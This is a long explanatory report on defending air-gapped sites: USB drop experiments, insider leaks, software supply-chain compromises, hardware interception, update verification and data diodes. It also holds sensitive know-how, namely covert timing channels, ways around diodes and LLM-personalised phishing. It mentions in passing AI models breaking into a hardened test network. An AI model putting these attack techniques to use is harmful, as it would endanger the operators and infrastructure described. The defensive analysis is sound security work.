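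The first finder opened a file within six minutes, and half of the openings came within 6.9 hours, so a daily sweep of the grounds would come too late for many drives. Finders opened 45% of unlabelled drives, and adding labels or keys made no statistically significant difference. They opened 50% of drives marked "confidential" or as exam solutions and 53% of those attached to keys. They opened only 29% of drives with a return address, probably because they could contact the owner without looking inside.

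Of the 62 finders who answered a survey, 68% said they had wanted to return the drive and 18% said they were curious. They had just learned that they had been tricked, so they may have given answers that made them look better. Among the consenting finders of drives with personal files, 13 first opened holiday photographs and 14 first opened the CV that would have identified the owner. Most respondents took no precautions. A few protected their own computers by using someone else's, including one who wrote, "I sacrificed a university computer." That habit is a greater risk to an employer than carelessness at home.

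Other tests found lower rates. In 2015 CompTIA, a trade association, had 200 drives planted in busy public places in four American cities. Finders of 17% of the drives followed the instructions in a text file, according to Security Today's *Study Shows Employees are Putting Their Companies at Risk* (2015). More people may have plugged a drive in without following the instructions. In 2025 Clusil, a Luxembourg information security association, left 240 drives around the country and recorded that 16% were opened, according to Paperjam's *The red USB key, the little weakness that will lose you*. One finder was an analyst whose job was to spot intrusions. Clusil concluded that ten years of awareness campaigns had not changed behaviour, but it based this on a comparison with CompTIA's test, which counted a different action in a different country.

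*Is this your USB?* (2025) comes closest to testing a guarded site. It covered a university, two government agencies and a non-governmental organization. Finders activated 8.5% of 235 drives, but this rate combines all four organizations, and the rate at the agencies may differ.

A widely quoted test by the US Department of Homeland Security deserves less trust. *'Idiots' simplify hacking, CSC director tells news agency* (Washington Technology, 2011) cites a Bloomberg report that 60% of people who picked up drives or discs outside government and contractor buildings plugged them into office computers, rising to 90% if the item had an official logo. Both percentages exclude people who left the items alone, and the news reports do not give the number of people who picked one up. The Next Web (2011) noted that the department had not yet published its full study.

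A campus is a poor model of a guarded site. Most of the Illinois respondents were students, and only seven of the 62 were staff. The experiment could detect that someone had opened a file only if the computer was online, so it would have missed anyone using an air-gapped machine. At a guarded site, an attacker has to get the drive near the staff, who may lose their jobs for using it, and the finder then has to choose an isolated computer over an office one. The 45% figure is therefore probably far too high for such a site. But even experts plug in drives they find. In a survey of 300 IT professionals at a 2013 security conference, 78% admitted having done so, according to IT Business Edge's *Thumb Drive Security Failures as Widespread as Ever*.

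### Many drives and a small probability

Suppose an attacker leaves n drives and the chance that someone connects a given drive is p. The chance that nobody connects that drive is 1 − p. If the finders act independently, the chance that nobody connects any of the drives is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that someone connects at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per drive | At least one of 5 drives | At least one of 100 drives | Drives needed for an even chance |
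|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (the Illinois campus) | 95% | almost 100% | 2 |
| 8.5% (the mixed test of 2025) | 36% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% | 1,386 |

To keep the risk from a hundred drives to 5%, a site would need staff who connect only one found drive in 2,000. Training has never been shown to bring the rate close to that, and if it halves p, an attacker can offset the gain by leaving about twice as many drives.

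Differences between people raise the attacker's chance of success. If 99 employees would never connect a found drive and one always would, the average is 1%, but an attacker who gets a drive to each of the hundred is certain to succeed. But finders do not always act independently. When one Luxembourg organisation found several identical drives on its site, it called an emergency meeting and isolated them within 45 minutes. After such a warning, people are much less likely to connect the remaining drives. In the Illinois experiment, however, finders went on opening drives even after news of it had spread online by the second day.

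The same arithmetic applies to drives that staff carry for work. If each weekly transfer has a 1% chance of bringing malware into the isolated network, the chance of at least one infection in a year is 41%. This risk matters more than lost drives at most sites, because the known malware for air-gapped networks has mainly travelled on drives that employees already used.

Most evidence on training comes from studies of email phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees who saw a training page after falling for one did not get better at resisting later ones. Other training may work better, but a site should not rely on it to make p very small.

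Blocking a USB port protects the computer even if the finder plugs in the drive. If a site disables USB storage on 98% of its isolated computers and finders choose among these computers at random, then with five drives and a p of 45%, the chance that at least one drive reaches a working port falls from 95% to about 4%. Training alone would have to reduce p to 0.9% to do as well. Finders do not choose at random, however, because someone whose drive fails in one computer may try others until it works. The last few open ports therefore carry more risk than they would if the choice were random, and so do exemptions like those the US military allowed from its thumb-drive ban.

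### People who act knowingly

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network in 2009 and 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks. The military had banned thumb drives for most of that period, but analysts' computers could still write discs. In an online chat, Manning described bringing in a rewritable disc labelled as Lady Gaga's music, erasing the songs and replacing them with classified files. The network's lack of an internet connection did not prevent the copying, and the army's monitoring did not catch it. Investigators learned of it because the other person in the chat reported her.

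Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered systems for the US National Security Agency (NSA), took a large number of its secret files in 2013. In his memoir he describes carrying them out of an NSA site in Hawaii on tiny memory cards, which he sometimes hid inside a Rubik's Cube. Administrators have to move files and connect storage, so his job gave him the ability to copy files and a reason to be seen copying them.

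There is no public proof that a foreign intelligence service recruited either of them. They acted on their own convictions, so nobody had to persuade them to take the documents. Both took data out, but an employee with the same access could have brought malware in, as the agent at Natanz did.

Some officials think air gaps encourage spies to recruit insiders. "Our networks are air-gapped, so people cannot do cyber attack on that," the head of the Indian Air Force, Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, said on 16 November 2026, adding that an insider threat was the result. Free Press Journal's *‘Espionage, Not Honey Trap’* (2026) reports his remarks alongside the trial of a wing commander accused of giving secrets to a suspected Pakistani operative, and the October arrest of a sailor whom a Pakistani operative had allegedly lured online. Dixit was too confident about cyber attacks, since malware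 has often crossed air gaps on drives. His point about insiders is plausible, but spies recruited insiders long before computers existed, and these cases do not show that air gaps have made recruitment more common.

### Whether a more capable attacker is more persuasive

Skilled attackers can gain physical access by recruiting people online, and recent experiments with AI give some idea of how far skill can raise p. An email can start an attack that staff then carry across an air gap, though the email cannot cross the gap itself.

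For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 university staff in Germany. About 4% clicked on the link in a generic email, whether a person or an AI had written it. When AI models searched the web for each recipient and wrote a personal email, 10% clicked, at a cost of about three cents per email. A phishing researcher who spent seven minutes on each target got 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, though with so few emails the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%.

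The study used modest models that an attacker could run privately, and the university had warned staff beforehand. *AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, the institute behind the study, gives these as reasons to expect higher rates in practice. However, the university had set its spam filter to let every email through, which a real attacker could not arrange. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found that AI and human experts did equally well, with 54% of recipients clicking in both cases, against 12% in a control group. That study had only 101 participants across four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

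Knowledge of the workplace also helps an attacker. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails with four levels of detail, from the name of the employer up to a colleague and a shared project. The odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose 28% with each extra level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details made workers suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so the study is better evidence of what seems convincing than of how many people would click.

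AI models can also be more persuasive than skilled people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with elite debaters and professional fundraisers. After a text chat, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, an AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it only matched debaters who had trained against it. A shift of 12.9 points in political opinion had shrunk to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

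None of these studies measured insider recruitment. Clicking a link takes a second, and giving away part of a bonus costs pennies, but an insider risks prison and may have to keep up a deception for months. The volunteers in the persuasion studies were also paid to stay in the conversation, while a cleared employee can end it and report the stranger.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that chats with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, mostly among people who already supported the cause. If recruiting insiders works similarly, an AI recruiter would do best with employees who already have a grievance or need money, and poorly with contented ones.

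Cheap AI may matter more by raising n, because it lets an attacker approach every employee instead of a chosen few. But each approach gives the defender a chance to notice. If one employee in twenty reports a suspicious approach, the chance of at least one report from a hundred approaches is over 99%. Attackers can reduce that chance by making their approaches less suspicious. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, workers who did not intend to click became less likely to report an email, and more likely to delete it, as the emails became more detailed. A site should therefore make reporting easy and never punish someone for reporting late.

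### Two-person rules, vetting and transfer logs

After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA announced a two-person rule that required two system administrators for certain sensitive actions. Suppose one employee in 10,000 would betray the site in a given year. A site with 1,000 people able to copy files alone has about a 10% chance of at least one betrayal that year. If every transfer needs a second person, assigned at random, a disloyal employee has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being paired with another disloyal employee. The protection is much weaker if disloyal employees can choose their partners, or if the second person approves transfers without looking at them. To check that the second person is looking, an assessor should watch some transfers and ask them what was in the files.

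Reducing the number of people with access also helps. In the same example, a site where only ten people can move files has a 0.1% chance of a betrayal each year, even if it doesn't require a second person for each transfer. The NSA said in 2013 that it planned to cut about 90% of its system administrators by automating their work.

Vetting is meant to lower p by examining people's backgrounds, finances and contacts. Manning and Snowden both held security clearances, so it misses some people. Because insiders are rare, most of the people it flags are also likely to be innocent. If one of 1,000 employees were a future insider, a check that caught 90% of future insiders and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would probably flag the insider, along with about 50 innocent people. Checks also go out of date. Dixit named loan sharks among the dangers to Indian personnel, and an employee may fall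 into debt years after passing a check. Periodic reviews and confidential help with debts can reach such a person before a recruiter does.

Reviewers who read transfer logs can catch an insider who has passed every check. Manning copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables, far more than an analyst's daily work required, and an alert on the number of files each user copied could have exposed this early. A patient insider can stay below any limit by taking a little at a time, so reviewers should also compare each transfer with the task that justified it. Administrators should not be able to change the logs of their own actions. One way to ensure this is to send each entry immediately to a separate computer that someone else controls.

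## Bringing in software updates, data and equipment

A site can vet its own staff and log what they carry in, but much of it comes from other companies. An isolated network needs patches, which correct flaws in software, and malware signatures, which antivirus programs use to recognise known threats. Factories need new recipes, and military headquarters need new maps. Controllers need new firmware, the software built into a device, and worn-out parts need replacing. Logiq, a British security company, warns in its explainer *What is IMPEX?* that staff with no authorised way to bring such things in will find unofficial ways, such as using personal storage devices.

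### The patching dilemma

A site that refuses updates keeps publicly known flaws. When a vendor releases a patch, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. But installing an update means running the supplier's code, often with full control of the machine. The site must therefore trust the supplier and every company whose code the supplier has reused, and an attacker who has broken into any of them could exploit that trust.

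In August 2018 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC connected a new production tool to its factory network without first scanning it for viruses. The tool carried a variant of WannaCry, a self-spreading program that exploited a Windows flaw Microsoft had fixed 17 months earlier. Many of the factory machines still lacked the fix. TSMC expected the resulting disruption to cut its revenue for the quarter by about 3%.

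An isolated site does not have to patch everything equally fast, because an outsider can exploit a flaw only if something crosses the boundary and reaches it. The most urgent flaws are therefore those in the scanning station, engineers' computers and the programs that open suppliers' files. Patching a controller that exchanges data with only two other machines can usually wait.

### When the update was the attack

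In 2014 attackers used the websites of industrial suppliers to distribute a spying program called Havex. Help Net Security's *Havex malware targets ICS/SCADA systems* reports that the attackers broke into the sites of three companies, in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, and replaced genuine installers with versions containing Havex. Two of the companies sold software for managing industrial systems remotely, and the third made industrial cameras. Netresec's *Full Disclosure of Havex Trojans* names MB Connect Line, a German maker of industrial routers, among the affected suppliers. Few people outside industry would download such software, so the attackers could reach plant engineers without having to identify them first.

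The attackers who breached SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, put a program on its build server, the computer that turns source code into a finished product. Whenever a build began, this program swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor, then put the original back. SolarWinds' programmers saw only clean code, and the company signed the altered software as genuine. About 18,000 customers received the update in 2020, but the attackers then broke into only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

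XZ Utils is free compression software included in most versions of Linux, and for years one unpaid volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 used that access to release a version with a backdoor. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it five weeks later while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

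The makers of Havex, the SolarWinds backdoor and the XZ backdoor planned to communicate with infected machines over a network, so they would have gained little behind an air gap. The SolarWinds backdoor checked that it could look up an internet address before it did anything else. But a saboteur could use an update to deliver a program like Stuxnet, which would need no further instructions.

Some recent attackers have tampered with the delivery of updates rather than the vendor's code. *Notepad++ Update Servers Hijacked in Targeted Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) describes how attackers took over the free text editor's update servers and for months sent malicious installers only to selected users. A commentator quoted by Information Security Buzz says the attackers used internet addresses to pick out East Asian telecoms and financial companies, while millions of other users received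 clean copies.

Security software is an attractive target because it updates often and usually has full control of the computer. On 20 January 2026, customers of eScan, an Indian antivirus company, received malicious updates. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the malware stopped infected computers from receiving further updates. eScan confirmed that someone had accessed a regional update server but, according to SecurityWeek, objected to the label "supply chain attack". *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in November an attacker sent a malicious update to nearly 3,000 servers running the security program cPGuard.

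Suppliers may be the best way across an air gap for a highly skilled attacker who has no physical access. Their networks are connected to the internet, so the attacker can explore them and see the effect of each attempt, which isn't possible on the isolated network. The site's own staff then carry the compromised software, data or equipment inside. The AI models that broke into AISI's hardened test network would presumably find many small software companies easier to break into.

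### Equipment that someone opened on the way

Tampering with hardware usually takes resources as well as skill. The best public evidence comes from NSA documents that journalists published in 2013 and 2014. In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published pages from a catalogue of the agency's bugging devices, dating from about 2008. One device, COTTONMOUTH-I, hid a radio transmitter and receiver in a USB plug, and 50 of them cost about $1 million. The following month the *New York Times* reported that such implants could communicate with a briefcase-sized relay station up to eight miles away. A radio implant of this kind defeats an air gap by carrying commands in and data out.

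Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* (2014) includes a 2010 NSA newsletter describing how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to customers. Staff took the equipment to a secret workshop, installed implants, repackaged it and put it back in transit. A photograph shows them opening a box from Cisco, the American network equipment maker. One implant took several months to contact the agency.

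These operations needed someone to handle the equipment. According to the *New York Times*, a spy, a manufacturer or an unwitting user had to insert the radio hardware in most cases. The agency also had to know which parcel was going to which customer, and a radio implant needed a relay within range. A more skilled attacker could make a smaller implant or find a delivery date in a supplier's sales system, but someone would still have to open the box to install the implant. Firmware is the exception because an intruder on a manufacturer's network could alter it before the device left the factory.

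The documents show what one very well-funded agency could do by 2010, but not how often it did this to air-gapped systems. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had put software in nearly 100,000 computers, but the agency had installed most of it over networks.

A buyer can make interception harder by hiding which site an order is for. In 2015 Cisco's security chief said the company shipped equipment to unrelated addresses for some worried customers. A site can also buy spares from ordinary stock before it needs them, which avoids urgent orders that could help a spy identify the right parcel. On arrival, staff can check the seals, then weigh and X-ray the device and compare it with one bought elsewhere. This should reveal an added circuit board, but not altered firmware or a flaw the manufacturer built into every unit.

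### Six steps for an import

A careful site obtains each update by two routes, checks its signatures and hashes, tests it on a copy of the network, waits before installing it, and then watches what happens. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC's guidance on moving data between networks calls this kind of sequence a pipeline, in which each stage builds confidence in the data.

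Staff might **download the file by two routes**, once from the office and once through an internet provider that nobody associates with the site, then compare the copies. This would probably have exposed the Notepad++ attack, which depended on recognising the victim's address. The two downloads should be on different days. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026) describes attackers who tampered with a backup program's files in short bursts and restored the genuine ones straight afterwards. Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) locates the tampering on the vendor's own servers, so two downloads during the same burst could have matched. Comparing copies also fails when every customer receives the same malicious file, as with SolarWinds.

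Without a signature check, someone at any point in the supply chain could replace a software update with malicious code unnoticed, according to slides published by the National Cryptologic Foundation. Signing starts with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the update file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 256 bits long, and changing a single character of the file changes about half of those bits. The vendor combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

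In November 2026, researchers found malware in two free Windows tools on the developer's official website. IntelFusions' *Hackers poisoned Q-Dir and DesktopOK downloads with a RAT* (2026) reports that the files did not match the hashes on the download page, so a hash check would have been enough to detect the tampering. But an intruder who can also edit that page can post a matching hash. The isolated site should therefore get the hash some other way, for example by telephone.

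The malicious installers also contained a genuine signed copy of the program, which ran normally while the malware installed itself. In a similar attack described in *Siemens Software Center Vulnerability Exploited in ClickFix Malware Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026), attackers paired a genuine signed Siemens program with malicious library files for it to load. Staff therefore need to check every file in a package, not just the main program. They should also check the version number, because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

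A signature check cannot detect malware signed with the vendor's own key. Borecraft reports that from 8 April 2026, the official website of DAEMON Tools, a program for handling disc images, distributed malware signed with the developer's genuine certificate. The malicious SolarWinds update would also have passed a signature check.

**Testing on a copy of the network** is the best way to catch honest mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty data file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and a single test machine would have revealed the problem within minutes. Testing is less effective against malware that waits for a set time or particular equipment. The SolarWinds backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks, and Stuxnet's valve attack would never have started on a copy without the right arrangement of centrifuges. Testers can set the clocks forward to trigger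 some timers, but few sites can afford a copy that includes the machinery.

**Delay.** Waiting gives other customers time to find the problem first. How long is long enough varies a great deal:

| Attack | Time from malicious release to discovery |
|---|---|
| eScan (2026) | Less than a day |
| XZ Utils (2024) | 34 days |
| Notepad++ (2025) | About six months |
| SolarWinds (2020) | More than eight months |

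A 30-day wait would have stopped only the eScan update, while a 60-day wait would also have stopped the XZ backdoor. Most widely used versions of Linux escaped that backdoor because they adopt new software slowly. But waiting works only if other customers are attacked and notice, so it offers little protection against malware that stays inactive everywhere except at one particular plant. Someone also has to check for warnings again just before installation, since the isolated network will not receive them.

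Staff can **install an update in stages**, starting with one machine or a standby system and keeping the old version ready. This reveals faults that appear only on real equipment and limits the damage they do. However, restoring the old version may not remove malware, because the malware may already have copied itself elsewhere.

Isolation makes it easier to monitor a network for malware. On an office network, a new program that looks up an internet address attracts no attention, but on an isolated network almost no program needs to do this. An alert on such lookups would have caught the SolarWinds backdoor when it tested its connection. Malware that never tries to communicate is much harder to spot, so staff should also regularly compare the programs in the controllers with copies stored offline.

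### Trusting the tools that build the software

A site that distrusts a vendor's finished program might ask to read the source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why that may not be enough in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, with two hidden additions. When it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted a secret password. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both additions into that version.

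The attacker could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but each new compiler would pass the additions on to the next. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Reproducible builds are a partial defence. The developer arranges the source code and build instructions so that anyone who follows them produces the same file, bit for bit. Independent groups then build the program and compare hashes, which exposes tampering if the attacker has compromised only one build server. This could have caught the SolarWinds backdoor if outsiders had been allowed to build from the source. It would not have caught the XZ backdoor, because Jia Tan had put the malicious material in the package that everyone built from. To find it, someone would have had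 to compare that package with the project's public record of changes, which lacked one of the package's scripts.

Independent builders may also all use the same compromised compiler. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its builds are reproducible, the final file will be identical to the suspect compiler. A difference is a reason to suspect tampering, but a match proves little if the second compiler has been compromised in the same way.

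Most industrial vendors keep their source code secret, so their customers cannot run these tests. An assessor can still ask whether the vendor builds each release on two separately managed systems and compares the results. Even that would not stop a very skilled attacker who joined a project and wrote a flaw that looked like an honest mistake, because every build would contain the flaw.

### More patches to check

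On 1 May 2026 the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" (Ramirez, 2026, *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave*). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote that skilled people could now use AI to exploit old weaknesses "at scale and at pace", according to Computer Weekly. He expected a "forced correction" across all types of software. Vendors were already using powerful AI models to find and fix flaws in their own products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

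More patches make it riskier both to delay updates and to install them. Attackers can study each patch for clues to the flaw it fixes, and AI can help them turn those clues into an attack sooner. Each patch also needs checking. If a site can test five updates a week and 15 arrive each week, it will be 520 behind after a year, and its staff will be tempted to skip steps. Any update could also be malicious. As long as malicious updates are rare, a site that installs five times as many updates is nearly five times as likely to install a malicious one.

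According to The Record, the NCSC warned that delaying fixes could significantly increase the risk, and that some old technology may no longer be viable if nobody can secure it. That advice is for organisations in general, most of which are connected. An isolated site can reasonably delay patches for a long time on controllers deep inside the network while applying them within days on the machines that handle imports. It can also reduce the number of updates it has to check by removing software it does not need. AI may help check updates, for example by comparing two versions of a program and pointing out changes that the vendor has not explained, though attackers can test their changes against the same models.

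### If someone could forge a signature

AI has also raised doubts about some of the mathematics behind digital security. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement does not name the algorithms or mention software updates, so an assessor cannot tell from it whether any particular vendor's signatures are at risk.

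Forging a signature would let an attacker use skill instead of physical access. Stuxnet's makers used certificates stolen from two companies, perhaps through a break-in, but a forger would not need to steal a key or breach a build server. The forger would still have to get the falsely signed file into the site's supply, and a hash obtained directly from the vendor would still expose it if the hashing method was sound.

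Equipment that checks its own firmware is harder to protect because manufacturers often fix the public key, or the method of checking, in the hardware. The device can then go on trusting a signature method after someone has learned to forge its signatures. Ounsworth (2025) calls this danger "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a discussion on a NIST forum. On 2 December the NSA (2026) told owners of US national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures, because these may be difficult or impossible to add after purchase, and warned that some hardware may need replacing. New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

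To switch to a new signature method, an isolated site must import software that can check the new signatures, and its existing systems can verify that software only with the old method. The site should therefore switch while it still trusts the old method, and confirm the update's hash with the vendor in person.

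## What a data diode guarantees and what it does not

A data diode is a hardware device that passes data in one direction only. A power company can use one to send turbine readings to its office every second without giving the office a way to send commands back. Carrying the files by hand would be too slow, because the readings would be out of date before a disc arrived.

### A light source, a detector and no return fibre

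An ordinary fibre-optic link has a light source and a detector at each end. In an optical data diode, the sending end has only a light source, the receiving end has only a detector, and no fibre runs back. Even an attacker who controls every program on the receiving computer cannot send data back through the diode, because that end has no light source.

In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built a diode from about $70 of parts, while some commercial products cost more than $100,000. They used two media converters, small boxes that turn the electrical signals on a network cable into light. The sending box would not start a connection unless it detected incoming light, so they used a splitter to feed some of its own light back to it. They covered the receiving box's light source with electrical tape.

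The tape worked, but anyone with access to the box could peel it off and add a fibre. *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (Fernández Otero, 2024) describes a commercial product whose maker modified the optical modules so that one can only send and the other can only receive. An assessor should find out whether the receiving end has no light source or has one that is covered or disabled.

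Copper links are harder to trust than optical ones. Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways* warns that modern network equipment connected by only one pair of wires may use it to send data in each direction alternately. It adds that even an optical device is hard to verify if the sending and receiving circuits share a board, because the wiring could form a hidden return path. Waterfall sells a competing design, so it benefits from these warnings, but an engineer can look for both problems.

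### How a gateway imitates a two-way connection

Most network programs use TCP. In this protocol, two computers exchange three messages before any data moves, and the receiver then acknowledges what arrives. Over a data diode, the first message gets through but the reply cannot return, so the sender gives up. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt a plant by dropping these exchanges.

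A unidirectional gateway solves this with software on both sides of the diode. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) explains that the software imitates the missing half of each exchange. The program on the sender's side supplies the replies and passes the data over the diode in a form that needs no reply. The program on the far side then opens a new connection to the destination.

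According to Waterfall, its gateway copies a plant's database by having software on the plant side log in and ask for everything new since its last request. That software sends the new data through the diode, and software on the office side writes it to a matching database. For a programmable logic controller, the office side holds the latest readings and answers queries as the controller would. An office worker who sends a command to this imitation changes nothing in the plant.

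The plant's computers get no confirmation that data reached the office, because the acknowledgements they receive come from the plant side of the gateway. If the office database stops updating, its last readings may still look current. An assessor should therefore check that the database shows when each reading was taken.

Vendors disagree about how a "data diode" differs from a "unidirectional gateway". Owl Cyber Defense's *Data Diodes and “Unidirectional Gateways”* (2020) claims that rivals coined the second term for products that fail the certification standards for true data diodes. Waterfall claims that gateways are the next generation of the diode. Each account favours the company's own products, so a buyer should ignore the label and ask what physically prevents data from returning.

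### Sending a file without acknowledgements

Suppose a file takes 1,000 packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and the link loses one packet in 10,000, with each loss independent of the others. The chance that the whole file arrives is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The receiver cannot request a missing packet, but the sender can transmit every packet twice. The chance of losing both copies of a given packet is then one in 100 million, and about one file in 100,000 arrives incomplete.

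Losses are often not independent, however. Story and den Besten found that 99.99% of packet losses in their Linux tests occurred because the receiving program was too slow to empty its queue, and that neighbouring packets were often lost together. Two copies sent back to back could easily both be lost. If both copies were always lost or delivered together, sending twice would leave the success rate at 90%.

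Their own program, pydiode, sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, so copies of the same packet are not sent back to back. With this repetition, none of its 40,000 test transfers on Linux failed, whereas netcat, a standard tool that does not repeat packets, failed about 6% of the time. Another program, lidi, adds repair data that lets the receiver rebuild missing packets. With its default of 2% extra data, about 0.7% of transfers failed, and with 50% extra, none did.

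Sending data more slowly does not always make transfers more reliable. With one badly designed receiver, 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits per second and 99.6% at full speed. A site should therefore test a diode with its own computers and data. Story and den Besten note that commercial vendors do not publish reliability figures.

pydiode also sends a hash of the whole transfer, so the receiver can detect a failure. Somebody then has to telephone for another copy, unless the sender repeats everything on a schedule.

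### What each direction protects and leaves open

A diode that only lets data out of a plant's network protects control of the plant. The theory comes from the Biba integrity model of the 1970s, in which less trusted systems cannot corrupt a trusted system that receives nothing from them.

A diode that only lets data out does not stop secrets from leaking. If malware arrives on a contractor's laptop, the diode gives it a fast way to send out stolen files and feedback. If Natanz had sent live readings to an office network that Stuxnet's makers could read, they might have watched the effect of each attack and prepared a better version for the next infected laptop.

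An operator can restrict what goes out. According to Waterfall, a European drug maker uses a Waterfall gateway to copy production readings, but not recipes, to the office. Malware could still hide data in the readings. If a temperature goes out once a second and nobody needs its last digit, that digit can carry about 3.3 bits each time, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 77 seconds.

A diode that only lets data in protects secrets. The theory behind this is the Bell-LaPadula model of 1973. Story and den Besten write that if information cannot leave a system, its confidentiality is guaranteed even when an attacker has compromised the system. An intelligence agency can use such a diode to take in news reports and satellite images while keeping its own files inside.

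But an inward link lets an attacker keep sending malware, commands and corrections without waiting for somebody to carry in a drive. The attacker gets no replies but may not need them. If a pumping station's configuration must be one of sixteen possibilities, the attacker can send a version of the sabotage program for each in turn. Intelligence networks face a similar danger, because malware that cannot steal files can still delete or falsify them.

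### Whether the guarantee depends on the attacker's intelligence

The argument that greater intelligence does not help an attacker send information back through a data diode is that the link cannot carry a return message. In information theory, the capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which any method of encoding can send information through it. If nothing on the receiving side affects what the sending side observes, the return capacity is zero, so even a more intelligent attacker cannot find a method that works.

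A firewall offers no such assurance, because the connections it allows carry replies back. Story and den Besten also point out that a software flaw could let an attacker change its rules. The argument for the diode is sound, but it covers only the link itself. Greater intelligence can still help an attacker exploit the data that flows forwards, the equipment around the diode and the people who use it.

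Software at the receiving end has to process whatever arrives, and a skilled attacker may find a flaw that lets harmful data take control of it. The amount of code varies widely between data diode programs. pydiode has 1,887 lines, while lidi has 3,592 but relies on outside libraries with another 887,355. Not all of those lines touch incoming data, but they give an attacker far more places to look for flaws. A site can inspect the content with a cross-domain guard, though that inspection also has limits.

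Two diodes pointing in opposite directions restore two-way communication. Owl sells such pairs with fixed controls on the types of data that may pass each way, and claims that they are as secure as a unidirectional gateway. But an attacker can send a command through one diode and read the result through the other, so the protection depends on the controls. Owl also says that only the more secure side can start a connection, but malware already on that side could start one and receive commands through it.

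Administrators can create a return path by accident. Both halves of a gateway need configuring, and managing them from one computer connects the two networks that the diode is meant to separate. Story and den Besten joined their two test computers with an ordinary network cable to automate their experiments. This was harmless in a laboratory, but the same shortcut in a power station would defeat the diode.

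Old industrial equipment often uses serial cables, which may include wires that let the receiver signal the sender to pause. A compromised receiver could switch one of these wires on and off to send data back, so an engineer should leave them disconnected. Malware may also bypass the link by radio or sound if the computers are close together.

People can also carry false information back to the plant. Suppose an attacker on the office network changes the copied readings so that a tank appears to be overflowing, and a manager phones the control room to ask for a pump to be stopped. The false reading has reached the plant even though no packet went back through the diode. To guard against this, the plant can require operators to check their own instruments before acting on a call.

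### How acknowledgements reopen a channel

Sending data blindly into a secret network is unreliable, so engineers have looked for a safe way to let acknowledgements out. Even an acknowledgement that never varies can leak secrets through its timing. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, showed how malware on both sides could use it where a storage buffer sits between the two networks:

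1. The malware on the secret side stops collecting messages until the buffer is full.
2. The malware outside sends one more message, which gets no acknowledgement until a space opens.
3. The malware inside frees a space quickly to signal a zero, or waits twice as long to signal a one.
4. The malware outside times the acknowledgement and writes down the digit.

If the quick reply takes t seconds, the number of possible signals grows like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.618 every t seconds. The capacity is therefore log₂ 1.618 divided by t, or 0.694/t bits per second. Using more than two delays can raise it to at most 1/t. If t is one millisecond, two delays can leak a 256-bit key in under half a second.

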